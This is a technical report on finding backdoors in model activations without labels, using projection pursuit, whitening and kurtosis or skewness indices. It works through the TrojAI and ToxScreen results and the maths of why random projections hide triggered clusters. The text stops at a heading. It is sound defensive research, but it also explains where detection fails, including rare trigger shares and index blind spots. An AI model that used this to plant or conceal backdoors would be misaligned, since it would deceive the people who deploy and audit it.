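# Projection pursuit for finding backdoors and other anomalies in model activations without labels

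## Activations, backdoors and the search without labels

Projection pursuit is a statistical method for finding structure in data that have too many dimensions to plot. It searches for directions along which the data, projected onto a line, look least like a bell curve. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for tables with a handful of columns. A neural network's activations, recorded across many inputs, also form a table, but one with thousands of columns. Security researchers would like to find small groups of unlabelled inputs that the network processes differently from all the others, a task that suits the method. The standard example is the inputs that trigger a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal.

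### Activations, directions and projections

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The list that one layer produces for one input is called an activation. In a language model, each layer produces one activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a unit vector, a list of d numbers whose squares add up to one. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is a single number, the activation's position along that direction.

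Suppose a layer has only two neurons and six inputs have passed through it, two of them containing an attacker's signal.

| Input | Activation | Projection onto (0.8, −0.6) | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | (8, −6) | 10 | 0 |
| normal | (−8, 6) | −10 | 0 |
| normal | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 |
| normal | (−4, 3) | −5 | 0 |
| triggered | (5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 5 |
| triggered | (1, 5.5) | −2.5 | 5 |

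The triggered inputs can't be identified from either neuron alone, because their values on both fall inside the normal range. Projecting the activations onto (0.6, 0.8) separates them completely from the normal inputs, while projecting onto (0.8, −0.6) leaves them in the middle of the normal values. The separating direction is easy to calculate with the labels in the first column of the table. The average triggered activation is (3, 4) and the average normal one is (0, 0), so the difference, scaled to length one, is (0.6, 0.8). Projection pursuit tries to find this direction without the labels.

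### Backdoors, triggers and unusual mechanisms

Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. Some poisoning does harm without further action by the attacker. For example, a spammer who gets words from ordinary correspondence into messages marked as spam will cause the trained filter to give ordinary correspondence higher spam scores. A backdoor, also called a trojan, requires a second step. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that the attacker embeds the behaviour during training and invokes it later with a trigger, an input pattern the attacker chooses. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing misses the problem.

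*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, with triggers that range from crude to subtle. Some models respond to the token "pls", others to a sentence giving the year as 2027 or to a prompt written in Gen-Z slang. One family has no inserted signal, and each model in it turns negative whenever the conversation concerns a certain famous person. This kind of backdoor is presumably the hardest to detect from activations, because a model would represent famous people even without it.

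Attackers usually insert backdoors by poisoning the training data, but an attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly, and some backdoors are built into the network's architecture.

A search through activations can find a group of inputs with an odd internal pattern, but it can't tell whether anyone planted that pattern. It therefore covers backdoors and any other mechanism by which a model reaches its answer through an unusual internal route. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) uses the term "natural trojans" for vulnerabilities that arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data, such as treating a grassy background as evidence of a cow. Given a cow in a meadow, such a model produces the right answer, so the output doesn't reveal the shortcut. A method that flags these cases has found a real flaw, but the flag is a false alarm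 if the aim was to detect an attack.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. The programme's test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and research teams competed to identify the trojaned ones. The two leading approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is quick, and it did best on small models when the defender had reference models to compare. Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct the trigger. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful, especially as models grew. Detectors overfitted to individual rounds of the competition, techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and natural trojans and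 ordinary misclassification kept causing false positives. No team found a way to remove a trojan and confirm that it was gone.

Reese and colleagues are even blunter about large language models. They say the traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible because the space of possible inputs is so large and new triggers are so subtle. Their experience with such models is fairly limited, since only 194 of the models came from the programme's large-language-model rounds and the biggest had nine billion parameters. But larger models seem unlikely to make detection easier.

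### What the defender has to work with

Hughes and colleagues stress that whether a defender can detect a backdoor depends on what the defender can access. Three situations matter for a search through activations, and its prospects differ sharply between them.

**A poisoned training set.** A company has trained a model on scraped or bought data and can run every training example back through it. If an attacker added triggered examples to the data, the activations from those examples are in the pool that the defender searches. "Without labels" here means that nothing marks which examples are poisoned. The examples often do have ordinary labels (cat, dog, spam), and a defender may use those to search one class at a time. The main difficulty is the triggered share, the fraction of the pool that comes from triggered inputs. Hughes and colleagues poisoned 1, 5 or 10 percent of each training mixture,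 mostly 10. Reese and colleagues mention attacks that succeeded with 0.005 percent of the data poisoned, or 50 examples in a million.

The defender may be watching **a stream of inputs** to a model already in use. Triggered inputs appear only when the attacker uses the backdoor, so there may be none for months and then exactly one, which is too few to form a cluster. The defender can often compare each new activation with activations from inputs whose source is believed to be safe.

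Sometimes a defender has only a finished model and clean inputs, because they downloaded the model and the training data are unavailable or deleted. None of the activations come from triggered inputs, so there is no triggered cluster to find. The backdoor may still leave some trace on normal inputs. If it doesn't, the defender has to generate inputs and hope to hit the trigger. TrojAI deliberately focused on finished models because organisations often take models from third parties, and it mostly left out the search for poisoned examples within a dataset. Hughes and colleagues work in the same setting but also assume that the defender knows which bad behaviour to worry about. No method they tried revealed every backdoor. Their most successful one ranked about 24,000 candidate strings by how often each provoked the behaviour, but the researchers had put the true trigger on the list.

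In any of these situations, the defender may also have a trusted set of activations from inputs known or assumed to be normal. This provides much less information than labels would, because it supplies no example of the anomaly to compare with the normal activations. The defender therefore can't do the subtraction that produced (0.6, 0.8) above.

Detection is often easy with labels. TrojAI researchers took 40 language models with planted trojans, averaged the activations of inputs on which the trojan fired, subtracted the average for other inputs, and used the difference as a detector. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. With the best layer chosen for each trojan, the mean AUROC was 0.935 and the median 0.993, so most of these models had a direction that separated inputs that fired the trojan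 from the rest. Scores were near 1 when training had placed the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, and nearer 0.8 when the text could come anywhere later.

A related TrojAI experiment tried to search without labels. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on two smaller question-answering models, one clean and one poisoned with the trigger word "playfully". If the dictionary had captured the trojan, the trigger should have changed the set of active directions more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but comparisons between harmless inputs showed the same difference, and Reese and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. The models and methods both differ from those in the labelled experiment, so comparing the two doesn't show how much labels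 help. The experiment does show that a dictionary can contain directions that make sense to a human reader, such as one for quantities and another for music and media, and still fail to isolate the trojan.

### Covariance, principal components and whitening

The mean μ of a pool of activations is their average, about (1, 1.33) for the six in the table. The covariance matrix Σ describes their spread. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, 30 and 19.3 in the example, and the other entries are covariances, which measure how much pairs of neurons rise and fall together. The covariance here is −18.3, which is negative because the second neuron tends to be low when the first is high.

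The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal components. The leading one is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. In the example, the leading component is (0.8, −0.6), with variance 43.75, and the other is (0.6, 0.8), with variance 5.56. An analyst who reduced these data to one dimension in the standard way, by keeping only the leading component, would retain 89 percent of the variance but discard the trigger.

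The numbers are contrived, but the failure is familiar. Jones and Sibson (1987), in *What is Projection Pursuit?*, call principal components "something of a blunt instrument", because the method relies on large variation also being interesting. Werner Stuetzle demonstrates the problem in the encyclopedia entry *Projection Pursuit*. He took two well-separated clusters in a plane, added eight variables of pure Gaussian noise, and rotated the ten-dimensional result at random. The clusters were not visible in any of the 45 plots of one variable against another, or in the plot of the two largest principal components, but a search for a non-Gaussian plane found them.

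Before such a search, statisticians take variance out of the picture by whitening the data (older papers say "sphering"):

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is an activation and z is its whitened version. The matrix Σ^(−1/2) rotates the data onto the principal components, divides each component by its standard deviation, and rotates back. The whitened pool has variance one in every direction and no correlations. In the example, the normal inputs now lie at −0.71 along (0.6, 0.8) and the triggered ones at 1.41, while the values along (0.8, −0.6) run from −1.5 to 1.5. The two directions now have equal variance and differ only in the shape of the data along them, which projection pursuit scores.

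Data can be whitened in infinitely many ways, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares five of them, including the common PCA whitening, which doesn't rotate the data back to the original axes. The choice matters for interpreting individual coordinates but not for projection pursuit, which searches over every direction.

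Two other choices do matter: how to handle small eigenvalues, and which data to estimate μ and Σ from. Some eigenvalues of a real covariance matrix are close to zero, and dividing by them amplifies noise. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020), a paper on learning features from images, describes two usual remedies, which are adding a small constant to every eigenvalue or keeping only the largest components. Dropping components is risky for a defender because it can remove the trigger before the search starts, as keeping only one component would in the example. If μ and Σ come from the whole pool, the triggered inputs affect how they are themselves rescaled. If they come from a trusted set, only normal variation is scaled to one, and triggered inputs may stand out by distance alone. The four normal activations in the table have no spread along (0.6, 0.8), so any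 displacement in that direction would be obvious against that reference.

### Where projection pursuit came from

Joseph Kruskal suggested the idea behind projection pursuit in 1969. Jerome Friedman and John Tukey produced the first working version and named it in 1974, in *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis*. They had noticed that researchers who rotated data on an interactive display tended to stop at views where many points bunched tightly but the data as a whole stayed spread out. To automate this search, they scored each direction with a projection index, which multiplied measures of overall spread and local density, and had a computer adjust the direction to raise the score.

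The index worked on their examples, but the reason for its particular formula was unclear. Jones and Sibson later showed that, once the data are white, the density part of the index amounts to rewarding departure from a parabola-shaped distribution, which is an odd benchmark. They preferred to decide first what an uninteresting projection looks like, then search for the projection furthest from it. Peter Huber, whose survey *Projection Pursuit* appeared in 1985, had independently reached much the same position. Both approaches treated the Gaussian as the uninteresting case and proposed entropy to measure distance from it. Among all densities f with mean zero and variance one, the integral of f log f is smallest for the standard Gaussian, so a high value means the projection is far from Gaussian.

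Stuetzle gives two reasons for the choice. First, the mean and covariance describe a multivariate Gaussian completely, so whitened Gaussian data have no structure left to find. Second, most projections of high-dimensional data look roughly Gaussian under fairly general conditions, so one that doesn't is worth examining. His real-data example uses measurements of 100 genuine and 100 forged Swiss banknotes. Principal components separate the genuine notes from the forgeries. Projection pursuit, run without those labels, suggested that the forgeries fall into two groups, which the principal components had not revealed.

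The statistician J. C. Gower objected at the time to using the Gaussian as the benchmark, arguing that one could make an equal case for the uniform distribution, or for any distribution with a single peak. Dayal (2011), in *A New Algorithm for Exploratory Projection Pursuit*, takes the objection further, arguing that real data are so far from Gaussian that many projections will score highly and reveal nothing useful. His example is RANDU, a bad random number generator from the 1960s. If you plot its output in triples, the points fill a cube, but they all lie on 15 parallel planes. Both the cube and the planes are strongly non-Gaussian, and different indices detect one or the other. Anyone who knows that the data came from a random number generator expects the cube and cares only about the planes, but a Gaussian benchmark doesn't take that knowledge into account.

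This is a serious worry for activations, because much of a network's normal behavior could also look non-Gaussian. Dayal proposes replacing the Gaussian with a second dataset and searching for the directions along which the data differ most from it. A trusted set of activations would work well as the second dataset. If none is available, he suggests making one by shuffling each variable separately, which preserves each variable's distribution but removes all relations between variables. A defender could do this with any pool of activations. But the shuffled copy would account only for the behavior of individual neurons, so the search would still flag every ordinary pattern that several neurons form together.

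## Why random directions look Gaussian

Most projections of high-dimensional data look roughly Gaussian, so a defender can't expect to find a backdoor by checking a few random directions. Triggered activations can lie far from normal ones and still overlap with them in almost every projection.

### The Diaconis–Freedman theorem

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved this for a fixed collection of n data points in d dimensions. The data don't have to be random. Only the direction is random, and every direction is equally likely. The theorem needs two conditions to hold as n and d both grow:

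1. Nearly all the points have about the same length. There is some σ² such that, for any tolerance ε, the share of points whose squared length differs from σ²d by more than εd shrinks to zero.
2. Nearly all pairs of points are close to orthogonal. For any ε, the share of pairs whose inner product exceeds εd in size shrinks to zero.

Then, for nearly every direction, the histogram of the projected points approaches a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ².

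Filling a d-dimensional vector θ with independent Gaussian numbers of mean zero and variance 1/d gives a random direction whose length is very close to one. For a fixed activation x, the projection θ·x is a weighted sum of these numbers, so over random choices of θ it is also Gaussian, with mean zero and variance |x|²/d. If all the activations have the same length, their projections all have the same Gaussian distribution.

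A defender, however, projects many activations onto one direction, not one activation onto many directions. Along the same random θ, the projections of two activations x and y have covariance x·y/d. If x and y are nearly orthogonal, this covariance is close to zero and the two projections behave like independent draws. Projecting n such activations onto one direction is therefore much like drawing n numbers from a single Gaussian.

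A slightly more careful argument uses the share of activations whose projections land in a given interval. Averaged over all directions, this share equals the Gaussian probability of the interval. How much the share varies between directions depends on how strongly pairs of activations tend to land in the interval together, and that tendency vanishes when nearly all pairs are nearly independent. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) gives a short proof that also checks pairs, and shows that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

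In *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012) use the example of the 1,001 corners of a simplex, the 1,000-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron. The corners are isolated points, all equally far apart, and very unlike a Gaussian cloud. But all except one of them lie on the coordinate axes, so projecting them onto θ gives the entries of θ, which are independent Gaussian numbers. The researchers print a random two-dimensional view of the simplex next to a plot of 1,001 true Gaussian points and ask the reader which is which.

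Real data behave similarly. Dasgupta and colleagues projected images of handwritten 1s, word counts from news articles about Canada, and recordings of the sound "s" onto random planes. Typical views looked Gaussian, or like several Gaussians of different widths laid on top of each other. The leading principal components of the same data suggested that non-Gaussian views existed.

Raw activations can violate the orthogonality condition. If they share a large mean, or if one component accounts for a fixed fraction of the total variance, many pairs will have large inner products. Whitening fixes both problems. In a whitened pool, the average squared inner product over all pairs is exactly d, so in 768 dimensions a typical inner product is about 28, while the average squared length is 768. After whitening, only the condition on lengths can fail.

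Whitening can hide clusters that a random projection of the raw data would have revealed, so a defender who whitens has to search for them. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that two clusters stay apart in a typical random projection if they start far enough apart. A random direction shrinks distances by a factor of about √d, which is 28 in 768 dimensions, so clusters 80 standard deviations apart would still show a gap of about three standard deviations. But whitening sets the variance along the separating direction to one, which leaves two equal clusters at most two units apart, however far apart they started. A random direction then shrinks that gap to 0.07.

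### Finite data and several directions at once

The theorem describes a limit but not how quickly the data approach it. Elizabeth Meckes gave bounds for finite n and d, first for single directions in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) and then for k directions at once in *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009).

Her measure of closeness to a Gaussian is the bounded-Lipschitz distance. Take any function with values between −1 and 1 and slope no steeper than one, and compare its average over the projected data with its average over the Gaussian. The distance is the largest gap that any such function can produce, so it runs from 0 to at most 2. The average distance over random choices of k directions is at most

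C^k · B / d^(2/(9k+4)) + σ(√k(A + 1) + k) / (d − 1)

where C is an unspecified constant above one, A is the average amount by which |x|²/σ² misses d, and B is the largest variance in any direction (for data with mean zero). The chance that a particular choice misses this average by more than ε is at most

√(π/2) · exp(−dε²/32B)

provided that ε is larger than 2π√(B/d). The exponential is the important part. As d grows, directions that are noticeably less Gaussian than average become extremely rare.

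For activations of realistic size, the bound on the average is weak. With d = 768, k = 1 and B = 2, its first term is above 0.7, while the quantity it bounds can be at most 2. Halving that term would require d to be about 90 times larger. So the bounds establish the trend but are too weak to show that random projections of a particular small model's activations are close to Gaussian. They also require a lot of data, because B is at least σ²d/n and stays small only if the number of activations grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions.

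The question of several directions at once matters because a defender might hope that a two- or three-dimensional plot would reveal what a single projection hides. Meckes (2011), in *Projections of probability distributions*, showed that typical projections stay close to Gaussian for k up to

2 log d / log log d

and that this is the best possible threshold without stronger assumptions. (The abstract of the 2009 paper had promised more than its bounds delivered, and she corrected it here.) The formula gives about 7 for d = 768 and 8.5 for d = 16,384. It describes growth as d goes to infinity, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they do suggest that plots of two or three random directions won't help.

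Her example for the upper limit on k is a set of 2d points, one at each end of every coordinate axis. Above the threshold, a k-dimensional Gaussian spreads over too much volume for 2d points to approximate it. She also cites a result by Bo'az Klartag that allows k to grow as a power of d, but it assumes a log-concave distribution. Such a distribution has a single peak, so the result doesn't apply to a pool with a distinct triggered cluster.

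Unlike a random direction, a single neuron is a fixed axis and can have a strongly non-Gaussian distribution. Arnese and Lacker (2026) prove in *Approximate independence of typical marginals of high-dimensional probability measures* that, for a broad class of distributions, most groups of k coordinates are nearly independent, for k up to the same threshold that Meckes found. If activations belong to this class, most small groups of neurons look much like Dayal's shuffled copy, with almost no relations between neurons. A trigger direction spread over hundreds of neurons would then be as hard to see in plots of a few neurons as in plots of random directions.

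### When activations differ in length

If the activations are nearly orthogonal but have very different lengths, the projection of each activation x onto a random direction is still Gaussian, with width |x|/√d. The histogram along a typical direction is therefore a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians, all centred on zero. Dümbgen and Zerial show that this mixture depends only on the distribution of lengths.

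Such a mixture has a tall peak and heavy tails. The usual way to measure this is excess kurtosis, which for a projection y with mean m is

kurt(y) = E[(y − m)⁴] / Var(y)² − 3

Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis makes it zero for a Gaussian. Heavy tails can raise this value without limit, and two sharp, equal peaks lower it toward its minimum of −2.

Javed (2026), in *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures*, derives the excess kurtosis of a large family of Gaussian mixtures along every direction. If the components share a centre and differ only in scale, it is

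3 · Var(W) / E(W)²

where W is the random factor that scales the variance. The direction doesn't appear in the formula, so the tails are equally heavy everywhere. The effect can be large. *Evaluating Gaussianity of heterogeneous fractional Brownian motion* (2025), a paper on random motion, works out the case of two widths and finds that the excess kurtosis is never negative. If one component has ten times the variance of the other, it can reach about 6, which happens when one point in eleven belongs to the wide component. *On nearly radial marginals of high-dimensional probability measures* (2008) even gives a mixture of two Gaussians as an example of a perfectly regular distribution with no approximately Gaussian projections at all.

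Heavy tails along a random direction don't necessarily mean there is a hidden group. The activations may just differ in length, and a defender has to measure whether they differ enough to matter in a given model. Changing the direction won't remove this effect. The defender could remove it by dividing each whitened activation by its length, but that would also erase any anomaly that consisted of an unusual length.

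### The kurtosis of two clusters

A backdoor that shifts triggered activations produces a different pattern, which depends strongly on direction. In the simplest model, a share p of the pool is triggered and the rest, q = 1 − p, is normal. Both groups are Gaussian clouds with variance one in every direction, and their centres are a distance D apart. The true direction runs from one centre to the other.

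Project the pool onto a direction whose cosine with the true direction is c. Each projected value is then

y = cD·s + noise

where s is 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for normal ones, and the noise is Gaussian with variance one. The variance of s is pq, so the variance of y is 1 + pqc²D².

The fourth cumulant is the fourth moment around the mean minus three times the squared variance. It is useful here because the fourth cumulants of independent quantities add up and a Gaussian's is zero, so the noise contributes nothing. The fourth moment of s around its mean is pq⁴ + qp⁴, which simplifies to pq(1 − 3pq). Subtracting 3p²q² leaves pq(1 − 6pq). Multiplying s by cD multiplies this by c⁴D⁴, and dividing by the squared variance of y gives

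kurt(y) = pq(1 − 6pq) c⁴D⁴ / (1 + pqc²D²)²

Along the true direction, c is 1 and the formula becomes pq(1 − 6pq)D⁴ / (1 + pqD²)². *The use of a common location measure in the invariant coordinate selection* (Alashwali and Kent, 2015) derives the same result in different notation.

The sign of the excess kurtosis depends only on the two groups' shares of the pool. It is positive when the smaller group makes up less than about 21.1 percent, because the small group looks like a heavy tail on the large one. Above that share it is negative, because the data look more like two peaks. At that share it is zero in every direction, so kurtosis can't detect the clusters however far apart they are. *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (2016) recommends combining kurtosis with skewness, the third-moment measure of asymmetry, for this reason. Skewness fails at 50 percent, where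 the two clusters mirror each other, but the two measures never fail at the same share.

### A backdoor in 768 dimensions

Suppose a defender has a pool of activations with 768 dimensions, a common size for small language models. One percent of the inputs are triggered, and the backdoor has moved them 10 standard deviations from the rest, so p = 0.01 and D = 10. That is a huge shift. Along the true direction the two groups barely overlap, and the excess kurtosis is

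0.0099 × 0.9406 × 10,000 / 1.99² ≈ 23.5

The excess kurtosis measured in a Gaussian sample of n inputs has a standard error of about √(24/n). With 10,000 inputs that is 0.05, so the backdoor would be easy to detect by measuring kurtosis along the true direction.

A random direction typically has a squared cosine of 1/768 with the true direction, because its squared cosines with 768 perpendicular axes add up to one. Excess kurtosis depends on the square of that number, about 1 in 590,000, so it drops to about 0.00016. The standard error doesn't get that small until n is close to a billion. Whitening lowers the typical excess kurtosis further, to 0.00004, because it shrinks the cloud along the direction in which the trigger stretched it. The defender would then need around 15 billion inputs.

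The same calculation for other shares, still with D = 10 and without whitening, gives:

| Triggered share | Excess kurtosis, true direction | Excess kurtosis, typical random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.85 | −0.0020 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 0.0007 |
| 1% | 23.5 | 0.00016 |
| 0.1% | 8.2 | 0.000017 |
| 0.01% | 0.98 | 0.0000017 |

A poisoning rate of one percent is close to the best case for kurtosis at this separation. At the 0.005 percent poisoning rate that Reese and colleagues mention, even the true direction would score only about 0.5.

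Skewness fades more slowly, with the cube of the cosine instead of the fourth power, and would be detectable in a typical random direction after about 30 million inputs. But detecting this slight asymmetry wouldn't identify the triggered inputs. Along such a direction, the means of the triggered and clean inputs are only 0.36 standard deviations apart, so using the projection as a detector gives an AUROC of about 0.60.

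In this pool, ranking inputs by squared distance from the mean detects triggered inputs with an AUROC of about 0.95, without needing a direction. The squared distance averages 768 for normal inputs and 866 for triggered ones, with a standard deviation of about 40 in each group. The ranking works this well only because the normal activations in the example are isotropic Gaussian noise. If activations also varied in length by 10 percent for unrelated reasons, the AUROC would fall to about 0.66, while the gap along the true direction would stay almost as clear.

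A defender who only tries random directions is very unlikely to find the true one. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the true direction would have an excess kurtosis of 3.7, which is easy to see with 10,000 inputs, but a random direction in 768 dimensions has less than one chance in 10⁴⁸ of getting that close. Even a cosine of 0.2 comes up only about once in 45 million tries. The best of a million random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.18 and a true excess kurtosis of about 0.08, and with 10,000 inputs, sampling noise would give some of the other directions higher scores. To reach the true direction, a search has to use the scores of the directions it has already tried to choose the next ones.

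## How the search works: scoring a direction and improving it

A projection pursuit search on activations has six steps:

1. Run inputs through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the mean and whiten.
3. Pick a starting direction and score the projection onto it with a projection index.
4. Change the direction to improve the score, and continue until it stops improving.
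5. Save the direction and exclude it from further searching.
6. Go back to step 3.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, ran a version of this search on three small language models to find directions that people could interpret. For each layer, they recorded a million activations at random token positions in passages of up to 1,024 tokens, so each activation reflected the text before it. A defender would also have to include the preceding text, because a trigger can come many tokens before the activation it changes.

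Whitening makes the rest of the search easier. According to Hyvärinen and Oja's *Independent Component Analysis* (2000), it solves half the problem of finding a full set of d directions. An arbitrary set has d² unknown numbers, but directions that give uncorrelated projections of whitened data must be at right angles to each other, which leaves only d(d − 1)/2. In 768 dimensions, this reduces the unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528.

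After whitening, the defender also has to convert the search result back to the original activation space. If the search returns w, an activation's score is w·Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), so the defender projects raw activations onto Σ^(−1/2)w. Raising the score by one means adding a different vector, Σ^(1/2)w, to the activation. Liu and Han keep separate "reading" and "writing" maps for this reason. A defender needs the reading map to flag inputs and the writing map to see what the trigger does to an activation.

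### Kurtosis, skewness and the triggered share

A defender who uses excess kurtosis as the index should maximise it when the triggered share is below 21.1 percent and minimise it when the share is between 21.1 and 78.9 percent. These are the shares (exactly 1/2 ± 1/√12) at which the factor 1 − 6pq in the two-cluster formula changes sign. *REPPlab* (2016), which describes a software package for projection pursuit, likewise recommends maximising kurtosis to find outliers and minimising it to find two clusters.

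Two of the six activations in the first table of this report are triggered. After whitening, excess kurtosis is lowest (−1.5) along (0.6, 0.8), which separates the triggered inputs from the rest. It is highest (−1.14) along (0.8, −0.6), the only direction that hides them completely. The search therefore has to minimise kurtosis to find the trigger here, because maximising it would return the direction that hides the triggered inputs.

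Minimising kurtosis when it should be maximised is just as bad. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) point out in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* that if the informative direction has positive excess kurtosis and everything at right angles to it is Gaussian, kurtosis is lowest in the Gaussian directions. Minimising it therefore leads a defender away from a rare trigger.

Squaring the excess kurtosis removes the need to choose between maximizing and minimizing it. Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta (2021), in *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit*, prove that for two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance, the square is largest along the linear discriminant, the direction that best separates the clusters. Statisticians normally compute this direction from labels, but in this model projection pursuit can search for it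 without them.

Squaring can't help at the two blind spots, 21.1 and 78.9 percent, but skewness still works there. For the two-cluster model it is

skew(y) = pq(1 − 2p) c³D³ / (1 + pqc²D²)^(3/2)

At 21.1 percent, pq is 1/6 and 1 − 2p is 1/√3, so two clusters 10 standard deviations apart have a skewness of 1.30 along the true direction. The standard error of the skewness is √(6/n), or 0.024 for 10,000 inputs. At 50 percent, 1 − 2p is zero and so is the skewness, so the defender has to rely on kurtosis.

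Radojičić and colleagues also calculated how many times more inputs a search without labels needs to locate the direction as precisely as a method with labels. The table below uses their formulas for clusters 10 standard deviations apart, and its last two columns show this ratio.

| Triggered share | Excess kurtosis | Skewness | Extra data, kurtosis | Extra data, skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.85 | 0 | 1.2× | never works |
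| 30% | −1.13 | 0.81 | 6.3× | 6.6× |
| 21.1% | 0 | 1.30 | never works | 3.2× |
| 10% | 4.1 | 2.28 | 3.8× | 1.7× |
| 1% | 23.5 | 3.46 | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 0.1% | 8.2 | 0.86 | 1.1× | 1.3× |

Kurtosis also performs poorly near its blind spot. At a share of 20 percent, it would need about 365 times as much data as a method with labels. The penalty looks very small for rare triggers, but these formulas assume a pool so large that the search has already settled near the right direction. They leave out the data needed to get there, which can be far greater in hundreds of dimensions.

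A defender who doesn't know the share can combine the two measures:

index = α · skew² + (1 − α) · kurt²

Radojičić and colleagues recommend α = 0.8. In their simulations in 10 dimensions, this combination reliably found the discriminant for most shares when given at least about 2,000 inputs, though it was still less reliable for shares near 21.1 percent. With smaller samples, skewness alone tended to do better, perhaps because third moments are easier to estimate than fourth.

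### Negentropy and kernel distances

Kurtosis is so sensitive to outliers that a single odd activation can produce a score comparable to that of a whole backdoor. If one value in a pool of 10,000 Gaussian values moves to 20 standard deviations from the mean, the excess kurtosis rises from 0 to about 14.6. In the earlier 768-dimensional example, 100 triggered inputs in a pool of that size produced 23.5.

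Negentropy avoids both this problem and the blind spots. It is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance as the projection, minus the entropy of the projection, so it is zero only if the projection is exactly Gaussian. But entropy depends on the whole density, which the search would have to estimate again for every direction it tries. *Projection pursuit based on Gaussian mixtures and evolutionary algorithms* (2019) avoids this by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the full data once, after which the density of any projection follows by simple algebra. However, fitting such a mixture in 768 dimensions would be hard.

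Hyvärinen and Oja describe two cheaper approximations. The older one, for a projection with mean zero and variance one, is

J(y) ≈ skew(y)²/12 + kurt(y)²/48

This weights squared skewness four times as heavily as squared kurtosis, which is the α = 0.8 combination again. It is just as sensitive to outliers as its ingredients. The newer approximation compares the average of some function G over the projection with its average over a standard Gaussian ν:

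J(y) ∝ (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²

A popular choice is G(y) = log cosh(y), which grows roughly like |y| instead of y⁴. The backdoor with 100 triggered inputs lowers the average of log cosh by about 0.10, and the single outlier lowers it by only 0.01.

Log-cosh still has the blind spot. A rare cluster lowers its average and two balanced clusters raise it, so at some share in between the average doesn't change. For clusters very far apart, this happens when the smaller cluster's share is about 22.5 percent, which is almost the same as for kurtosis. Log-cosh is also symmetric, so skewness can't compensate.

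Another option is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares entire distributions through a kernel, a function that measures how close two values are:

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(y, g)] + E[k(g, g′)]

Here y and y′ are independent draws from the projection, g and g′ are independent draws from a reference distribution, and k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2h²) for some chosen width h. The MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it can detect triggered inputs whatever their share of the data. In *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings*, Duembgen uses a mixture of Gaussians estimated from the data as the reference, because typical projections look like mixtures of different widths. This reference would suit activations that vary in length, since heavy tails shared by all directions would no longer produce a high score.

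The MMD is slow to compute because it compares every pair of projected values, or about 50 million pairs for 10,000 inputs each time the search scores a direction. It also responds weakly to rare groups, including inputs with a rare backdoor trigger. The kernel never exceeds one, which limits the effect of outliers but also means that moving 1 percent of the activations in a pool changes the MMD by at most 0.014 before any rescaling, however far they move.

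### Groups that differ in spread

A backdoor might change how widely activations vary as well as where they are centred. Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of the triggered and normal groups along some direction, and D the distance between their centres along it. Grozavescu and Girolami give the excess kurtosis as

kurt = pq[3(v₁ − v₂)² + 6D²(q − p)(v₁ − v₂) + D⁴(1 − 6pq)] / (pv₁ + qv₂ + pqD²)²

If the centres coincide, only the first term in the brackets remains. The skewness is zero and the excess kurtosis can't be negative, so the defender should maximise kurtosis whatever share of the inputs is anomalous. But the search finds wide groups much more easily than narrow ones. If 1 percent of inputs have ten times the variance of the rest along a direction, the excess kurtosis is 2.0. If their projections all collapse to one central value, the excess kurtosis is 0.03, which is less than its standard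 error for 10,000 inputs.

When centre and spread both change, the middle term can cancel the others. Suppose a trigger overrides normal processing and makes the triggered 1 percent of inputs all project to the same value. The excess kurtosis is zero if that value is about 2.4 standard deviations from the centre of the untriggered group, and negative if it is between about 0.75 and 2.4, even though the trigger is rare. The 21.1 percent rule holds only for groups with equal spread, so a defender who expects a rare trigger still can't be certain whether to look for positive or negative excess kurtosis. Skewness helps a little. At 2.4 standard deviations it is about 0.06, or just over two standard errors with 10,000 inputs.

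### The FastICA update

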